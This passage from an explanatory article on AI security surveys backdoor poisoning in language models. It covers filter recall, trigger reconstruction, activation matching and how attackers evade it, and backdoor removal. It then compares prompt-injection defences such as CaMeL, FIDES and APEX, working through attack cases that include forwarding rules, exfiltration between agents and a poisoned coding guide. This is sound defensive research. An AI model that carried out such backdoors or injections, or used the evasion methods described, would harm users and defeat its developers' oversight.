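A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents that it removes, the same quantity as a detector's true-positive rate. In Hu and colleagues' main runs, poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, or about 500,000 documents. A filter with 99% recall would leave

500,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 5,000 documents

With 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts. A filter would need 99.5% recall to cut 500,000 documents to that number, and some effect might remain even then. Results at such low doses were noisy, so 2,500 is not a precise threshold. The filter would still be well worth having, since the trigger worked on 20.0% of prompts in the comparable run with all 500,000 documents.

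A recall of 99% is also hard to achieve. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports an average recall of 98.4% across 19 poisoned datasets that combine images and text, where the other filters averaged 46.9% or less. It also removed 5.4% of the clean examples. At those rates, if one document in a thousand were poisoned, fewer than 2% of the removed documents would be poisoned. A developer with plenty of text might accept that loss, but *TraceGuard* relies on relationships within multimodal data and may do worse on plain prose.

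With a filter at 99% recall, the attacker also has to plant 100 times as many documents for the same effect. At HalfLife's survival rate, getting 500,000 documents into a corpus would take almost 13 million comments on pages with comment sections, or more than a billion with the extra filter. An attack on that scale through comments alone looks impractical. Getting 2,500 documents in would take about 63,000 comments without the extra filter and 6.3 million with it. These figures are rough, and the comments in Graf and colleagues' test averaged under 40 words, much shorter than the declarations.

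### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

On a capability test whose tasks don't contain the trigger, a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one, as Hu and colleagues' agents did. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that standard safety evaluations miss backdoors for the same reason when the trigger is something ordinary, such as the current year in the system prompt. Malware scanners miss them too, because they look for malicious code in a model's files and a backdoor is in the weights, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

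Testers can't try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^5, or about 3 × 10^22, possible five-token triggers. Even the right trigger may not reveal a weak backdoor. In the run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent wrote the command in only about 0.07% of tries with the trigger present.

Behavioural testing is more promising when the trigger is part of the setting. A tester can repeat the same tasks with a different date, city, language or company name and see whether the agent acts differently. The backdoors in Huang and colleagues' removal experiments had triggers of this kind, including the city of Reykjavik, a range of network addresses and a formal tone. Trying 50 values for each of three details takes 150 versions of a task if the tester changes one detail at a time. But *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several triggers at once, and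 testing every combination of those values would take 125,000 versions.

Testers can also run the model at a high temperature, which makes less probable outputs more common. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan*, this was one way to catch the credential-stealing agent in *SilentCall*, and auditing how its weights were distributed was another.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A model often memorises the examples that taught it a backdoor, and a tester can use this to recover the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on this idea at Microsoft. It needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger, and works in four steps:

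1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. The model often writes out text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings to get varied output.
2. Find fragments that recur in the output, since the trigger appears in many poisoned examples.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts.
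4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them clearly changes the model's answers.

The third step gives each candidate x a score, averaged over the prompts p:

L(x) = mean over p of [γ L_attention(x, p) + δ L_entropy(x, p) + ζ L_divergence(x, p)]

A candidate with a low score may be a trigger. The attention term is low when the prompt's tokens attend weakly to the candidate, because backdoored models tend to process a trigger separately from the rest of the text. The entropy term is low when the output becomes more predictable, and the divergence term is low when the model's normal answer becomes improbable. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

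The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one backdoored model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. However, an attacker can train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), which proposes training a poisoned model to name its own trigger, describes a backdoor that activates only when four short words appear in the right order.

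### Comparing activations

Another approach looks for prompts that a suspect model processes in an unusual way. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The two models are then compared on new prompts:

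score(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^reference(x), h_l^suspect(x))]

Here h_l(x) is the list of activations at layer l for the last token of prompt x, and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. A high score means the suspect model is doing something the reference model did not learn.

Prompts related to the trigger also score high, so a tester can narrow the search without guessing the exact trigger. One test backdoor made a model quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, a group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average.

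Simpler methods work when the trigger is already in the input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that linear probes could detect when "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a backdoor, were about to misbehave. The researchers could train the probes on generic pairs of contrasting statements without knowing the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, to study models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger.

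| Method | Models tested | Result | False alarms | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | A fixed trigger, and memorised fine-tuning examples |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | 7 to 9 billion parameters | Ranked related prompts above chance for all 8 backdoored models | Gives a ranking, not a verdict | A clean reference model, and test prompts related to the trigger |
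| Linear probes (*Compositional Threat Analysis*) | Sleeper agents | AUROC above 0.99 | Depends on the threshold | The trigger is in the input |
| Sparse autoencoders (*LLM Forensics*) | 1 and 8 billion parameters | Near-perfect F1 on prompts with the trigger | Very few, given the F1 | The researchers know the trigger |

The scanner's results are the most useful for someone who has downloaded a model and wants to know whether it is safe. But 13 clean models are a small sample. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on them. The last step of the scan also needs a way to recognise bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked whether answers to different questions became alike, and used a code-security tool to detect insecure code. Someone looking for an agent that leaks data would need another test.

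The scanner is also less suited to instructions planted on web pages. All its test backdoors came from fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples follow the marker that the scanner uses as its prompt. A changelog in the pretraining data has no such marker in front of it, so the model may not repeat it. The scanner can recover a trigger in plain words, such as a statement of the current year, but a trigger that is a topic has no fixed wording to recover. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's method on one of their backdoors and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

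Activation matching has nearly the opposite strengths. It did worst on a model whose trigger was an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompts resemble such a string. It scored 0.40 on that model and up to 0.85 on the others, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random rankings scored 0.16 to 0.31. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a tester with a more general set might do worse. Some prompts will score highest on any model, even one without a backdoor, so a person has to decide whether those prompts point to a backdoor.

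An attacker who knows about activation matching can train the model to keep its activations close to a clean model's. In tests on the Harry Potter backdoor, this pushed the related prompts as far down as 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. At weaker settings it worked up to 48% of the time and the prompts stayed nearer the top. The attacker apparently has to give up some reliability to hide the backdoor, though these tests covered only one backdoor.

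### Removing a backdoor

An application can drop an injected API response at once, but a developer who finds that a model has been poisoned has to retrain it from an earlier stage or try to repair it. Pretraining Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 data-centre chips, or about 1,700 chip-hours, while all of its post-training took about 100 chip-hours. Retraining a large commercial model takes far more computing time, and it helps only if the developer has found and removed the poisoned documents.

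Further clean training is much cheaper, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. Clean post-training left Hu and colleagues' command in place, while Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a language-switching backdoor with examples that directly opposed it. Graf and colleagues found a third pattern with planted opinions about companies. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's preferred company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the results were:

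| Parameters | After pretraining: clean | After pretraining: poisoned | After clean fine-tuning: clean | After clean fine-tuning: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the bias, and the larger model kept less of it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, however, the larger models were more vulnerable. The difference may come from what the attacker planted, since ordinary chat data can probably dilute a mild preference between two companies more easily than a rule about file paths.

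According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors in the original sleeper-agent experiments, and adversarial training, which uses prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, even made them harder to detect. A likely reason is that the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely.

More specialised repairs do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to bring out bad behaviour and then trains against it, improved backdoor removal even when the trigger was unknown. Huang and colleagues removed many unknown backdoors by adding one of their own and training it away, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar method. In *LLM Forensics*, turning off certain features stopped the model from switching languages. But the features that detected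 the trigger did not necessarily control the response, so turning off only the best detectors might leave the backdoor working.

Researchers can check these repairs because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether a repair removed the backdoor or only made it harder to find.

The company that runs Carlos's assistant usually has neither the training corpus nor the model's weights, so its main remedy is to switch to another model. Switching is much quicker than retraining, but the new model may have the same problem, because models from different developers may have trained on the same planted page. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of the documents in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb.

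## Checking actions and data flow

A classifier can miss an injection with unfamiliar wording, but Carlos's mail leaves the company only if the application creates the forwarding rule. Some defences therefore control which data reaches the model, where that data may go and which function calls the application runs, regardless of how an injection is worded.

### Passing on only the values a task needs

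An API response usually contains more than the task requires. To email a colleague, an agent needs only an address, but the contact record may also include a comments field that an attacker can write to. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, filter out the data the task doesn't need. When the agent is about to call a function, their software prompts a language model to specify the expected data, its format and any limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. The model then extracts the matching values from the response, and the agent receives only those.

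Extraction doesn't help much when Carlos wants a summary of an email, because the agent needs the whole text. So in a second step, the software shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a function. If it does, the software instructs the model to delete the part that prompted the call.

Yu and colleagues tested both steps together on AgentDojo, using an attack that presents the injection as an important message:

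| Model | Tasks completed without attacks: no defence | Tasks completed without attacks: with parsing | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: with parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

The defence stopped nearly every attack, but Qwen completed little more than half as many tasks as before. A language model does the extracting, so it is still exposed to the attacker's text. The researchers tested only three fixed attacks, and they acknowledge that a false value passes if it is in the right format. For example, if an attacker replaces the address in a contact record with their own, the parser returns the attacker's address because its format is valid.

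### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) records where each value came from. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available functions, then writes a short Python program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call functions. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program.

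Suppose Carlos asks an assistant to summarise his latest email and send the summary to his manager. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model summarise it and sends the result. A hostile email can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a call that creates a forwarding rule, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the email.

CaMeL also checks the arguments of each call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that every value has a tag listing its sources and the people who may read it. Before a call runs, a policy takes in the function, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". Such a policy could stop the program from sending a private file to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

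Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the planner work step by step but replaces untrusted values with variable names. When the quarantined model produces a new value from variables x_1 to x_n, FIDES labels it as follows:

label(result) = label(context) ⊔ label(x_1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(x_n)

The symbol ⊔ means taking the most restrictive label, so a mixture of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. A simple policy allows a consequential call only if the planner had read only trusted data when it chose the call. When the next step depends on an email, for example on whether it asks for a meeting, the quarantined model can answer only yes or no. This leaves no room for a command, but the attacker can still influence the answer.

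With these policies on, Costa and colleagues found no genuine successes among AgentDojo's attacks, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent on GPT-4o. But without attacks, FIDES completed only 41% to 59% of tasks in each of the four environments, while the ordinary agent without policies completed 70% to 99%.

CaMeL's designers reported a smaller loss. With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*).

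### Where the labels get lost

A multi-agent system can be vulnerable even when CaMeL protects every agent in it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent got the records from a database agent and pasted the summary into its instruction to a notification agent, which treated the whole instruction as coming from its user. An injection in the database therefore reached the notification agent's planning model, which added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

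The researchers' fix gives each message between agents separate fields for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps tool output out of the instruction field. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so this test provides little evidence about stronger attacks on current models.

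Labels can also disappear inside a model. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that agents routinely paraphrase, summarise and translate untrusted text, and that this text can determine which function an agent calls without appearing in the arguments. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that even in CaMeL's interpreter, a variable can keep its trusted label when an untrusted condition has decided its value.

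An attacker can also exploit choices already in the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes fake buttons that steer an agent down a dangerous branch of its own program. Refusals can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example, with a computer-checked proof, in which an attacker who sees refused calls and their arguments can learn about private notes. Revealing only the name of the refused function is harmless in that example.

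### Does the call serve the user's request?

Another group of defences lets the agent read everything and compares each proposed call with the task. Task Shield scores whether each call contributes to the user's request and rejects it if it doesn't. MELON runs the agent a second time with the same API responses but a neutral task. If the same call appears in both runs, the responses probably caused it. AttriGuard weakens any commands in the responses and automatically accepts a call if the agent still proposes it.

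MELON and AttriGuard look for what caused a call, not who authorised it. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number, the agent has to look it up, so an API response influences a payment the user authorised. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, built 24 cases of this kind and moved one required value from the user's request to a legitimate response. This harmless change made the call look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, it changed the score more than switching to an unauthorised recipient did.

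In the matched cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Ahad and colleagues designed these cases to expose this confusion, so the blocking rates are not estimates for everyday use. AttriGuard did better in live runs where injected text contradicted the user, cutting the rate of one unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%.

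### Permissions, sandboxes and contracts

An operator can also set limits that apply regardless of what the model has read. Permissions specify which functions an agent may call and with which arguments. A sandbox restricts the files and network addresses that a program can reach. If the mail assistant has no permission to create forwarding rules for outside addresses, no prompt from any of the three channels can make it create one.

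Fixed rules can be too strict for one task and too loose for another. Progent has a language model write rules for each task, and ordinary code enforces them. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, where it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack aimed at the model that writes the rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds tools of this type. They describe the result as preliminary because they tried only one handwritten adaptive attack.

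*APEX* (2026) describes a system that also specifies how the agent may derive each argument. In one example, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. APEX turns the request into a contract before the agent opens the notice. The contract lets the agent update the existing payment, but requires that the new amount equal the old amount plus the increase in the notice and that the recipient stay the same.

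An attacker has added a different account number to the notice, and the agent proposes a payment with the right amount and the wrong account. APEX works out the permitted values from the contract and its own log of earlier calls. It allows the call only if

v_k ∈ V_k for every argument k

where v_k is the proposed value and V_k is the set of permitted values. The account number fails this test, so APEX restores the original one and checks the call again before it runs.

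Some arguments, such as the text of a program, are too open-ended for this check. APEX therefore replaces certain values in untrusted content with random tokens and refuses any call that contains one. In one test, a poisoned coding guide told the agent to put an administrator account with a fixed password into a login script. The contract permitted a login script, but APEX had replaced the username and password with tokens, which exposed the attack.

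The APEX paper compares several defences on one agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table includes a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), which adds the attacker's tools to the agent's list.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | ASB: tasks completed under attack | ASB: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
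| None | 88.7% | 73.8% | 17.0% | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| Task Shield | 43.3% | 49.8% | 0.3% | 29.4% | 14.5% |
| MELON | 51.5% | 39.0% | 0.6% | 80.4% | 13.5% |
| Progent | 87.6% | 77.7% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 14.3% |
| CaMeL | 76.3% | 74.9% | 1.1% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 80.3% | 0.0% | 85.0% | 0.0% |

APEX had an attack success rate of 0% on five of six benchmarks and 0.56% on the sixth. The rate was also 0% on the subsets where the researchers adapted attacks to each defence, though the attacker had at most five rounds of attempts per case.

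The adaptive attack raised the success rate against CaMeL from 10.8% to 26.3% on 400 ASB cases. This is odd, because the attack changed only text in API responses, which CaMeL's planning model should never read. The APEX researchers had to supply CaMeL's policy for this benchmark, so their set-up may explain part of the result. An independent comparison would be more convincing.

### A backdoor triggered by the user's own request

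Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy, and the APEX tests did not include a backdoored model. Any claim about how these defences would handle a backdoor is therefore an inference from their designs.

Suppose an engineer asks a model to set up a computer, and the request contains the file path that triggers Hu and colleagues' backdoor. The model then writes the command that runs the attacker's script. Everything in the context came from the engineer or the operator, so FIDES would label it trusted and allow the command. CaMeL would not stop it either, because the backdoored model writes the program. Tool-result parsing would not help because there is no tool response to clean.

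MELON and AttriGuard check for the influence of API responses and would find none. Task Shield might well allow the download, since a setup script plausibly serves a request to set up a computer.

A check on the command can still stop the attack. A sandbox that allows connections only to approved servers would block the download, whatever caused the model to write the command. APEX might also refuse the command because the attacker's address appears neither in the request nor in any response that the contract draws on. But a contract for agent-written code can be loose, and this case has no untrusted content where APEX could place its tokens.

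A different model should also write the contract. If the backdoored model writes it, the same file path could trigger the backdoor at that step too. The main APEX tests used one model for both jobs.

Separating the plan from the data would help more against a trigger that arrives in an email. CaMeL's planning model never reads the email, and the quarantined model that reads it can't call functions.

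### When the user is the attacker

A typed attack causes a different problem, because the request and the harmful goal come from the same person. One example is the thief who asked Meta's assistant to link a new email address to someone else's Instagram account. Judging from their designs, CaMeL, Task Shield and APEX would all allow this. CaMeL would treat the message as trusted and write a program that links the address, Task Shield would find that the call serves the request, and APEX would write a contract that authorises it.

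The operator's permissions could stop this attack. The function that links an address could require a code sent to the address already on file. CaMeL's tags can enforce similar rules, for example by leaving a visitor off the list of people who may read another customer's records. The operator has to write these rules, since the visitor's request can't supply them.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that when an honest user pastes in hostile text, the labels are wrong from the start. If the application marked all pasted text as untrusted, the agent would need another way to follow instructions the user pasted deliberately.

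### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The most common objection to these defences is that they make agents less useful. An agent may discover only at the checkout that it has to log in, and a plan written earlier may not include that step. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning. It introduced 60 tasks that all require it and include helpful instructions from third parties. An agent using CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent. Progent also did much worse, because writing accurate rules for a large set of tools is hard.

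The evidence is mixed on whether better models write better plans. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate only from 87.5% to 82.1%, but it lowered Claude Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.0%, a larger drop than the older GPT-4.1 had.

Another approach, APEX, uses a contract that fixes the permitted actions but leaves their order open. In 5,486 attack cases, the agent failed to complete the user's task 813 times, and the contract check wrongly blocked legitimate work 218 times (4% of the total). APEX was tested on six benchmarks, but not on *AgentDyn*. Its designers also concede that a contract cannot fully cover a request such as "execute the TODOs in this email", where the user deliberately lets outside text choose the actions. They suggest setting limits on who may give instructions and asking the user when those limits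 change.

### Asking the user to confirm

If a policy blocks a call that might be legitimate, the application can ask the user to approve it. Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people click "yes" without reading. Costa and colleagues add that attackers can also manipulate the person deciding.

Labels can reduce the number of confirmation requests by letting an application ask only when untrusted data has influenced a call that sends money, shares private data or changes an account. The request should show the recipient and amount from the call itself, since the agent's description may leave out what the attacker added, as it does in covert injections. Confirmation would be less reliable against the backdoored setup command, because an engineer who has just asked for a setup script would probably approve one.

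### Harmless steps that cause harm together

Reading a private file and posting to a shared channel can each be normal steps, but in sequence they can leak the file. A check that looks at each call separately may approve both.

The APEX paper tests this problem with SCR-Bench, a set of 667 attacks that combine skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. In one group, the first skill finds a target and the second does something harmful to it. Attacks succeeded 86.2% of the time without a defence, 69.0% with Task Shield and 0% with APEX. The contract helps because it specifies which earlier results may supply the arguments of a later call. Data-flow tags can do the same if they survive every intermediate step. Neither helps when the user's request authorises the whole harmful sequence.

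### Attacks that change an answer without any action

An injection can also do harm just by changing the assistant's answer. CaMeL explicitly excludes such attacks from its scope. In FIDES, a hostile email can still make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could stop the assistant from passing on anything derived from untrusted text, but then it couldn't send summaries of emails from outsiders.

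The only successful attack on APEX in its skills benchmark was of this kind. A user asked for a report on economic data, and a hidden instruction in a skill told the agent to favour the United States. The agent wrote the report in the right place with permitted tools, but its choice of words and facts was biased. A user or operator could add a rule that reports must follow the data, but enforcing it would require judging the report's content.

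*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes the broader requirement that an agent's decisions depend only on the parts of untrusted data relevant to the task. This describes the goal well, but deciding what is relevant again requires judgement about the content. Slanted training data is even harder to catch with these checks. A poisoned model can give a biased answer about a politician without reading any untrusted text or calling a function, so data-flow tracking and permission checks have nothing to block.
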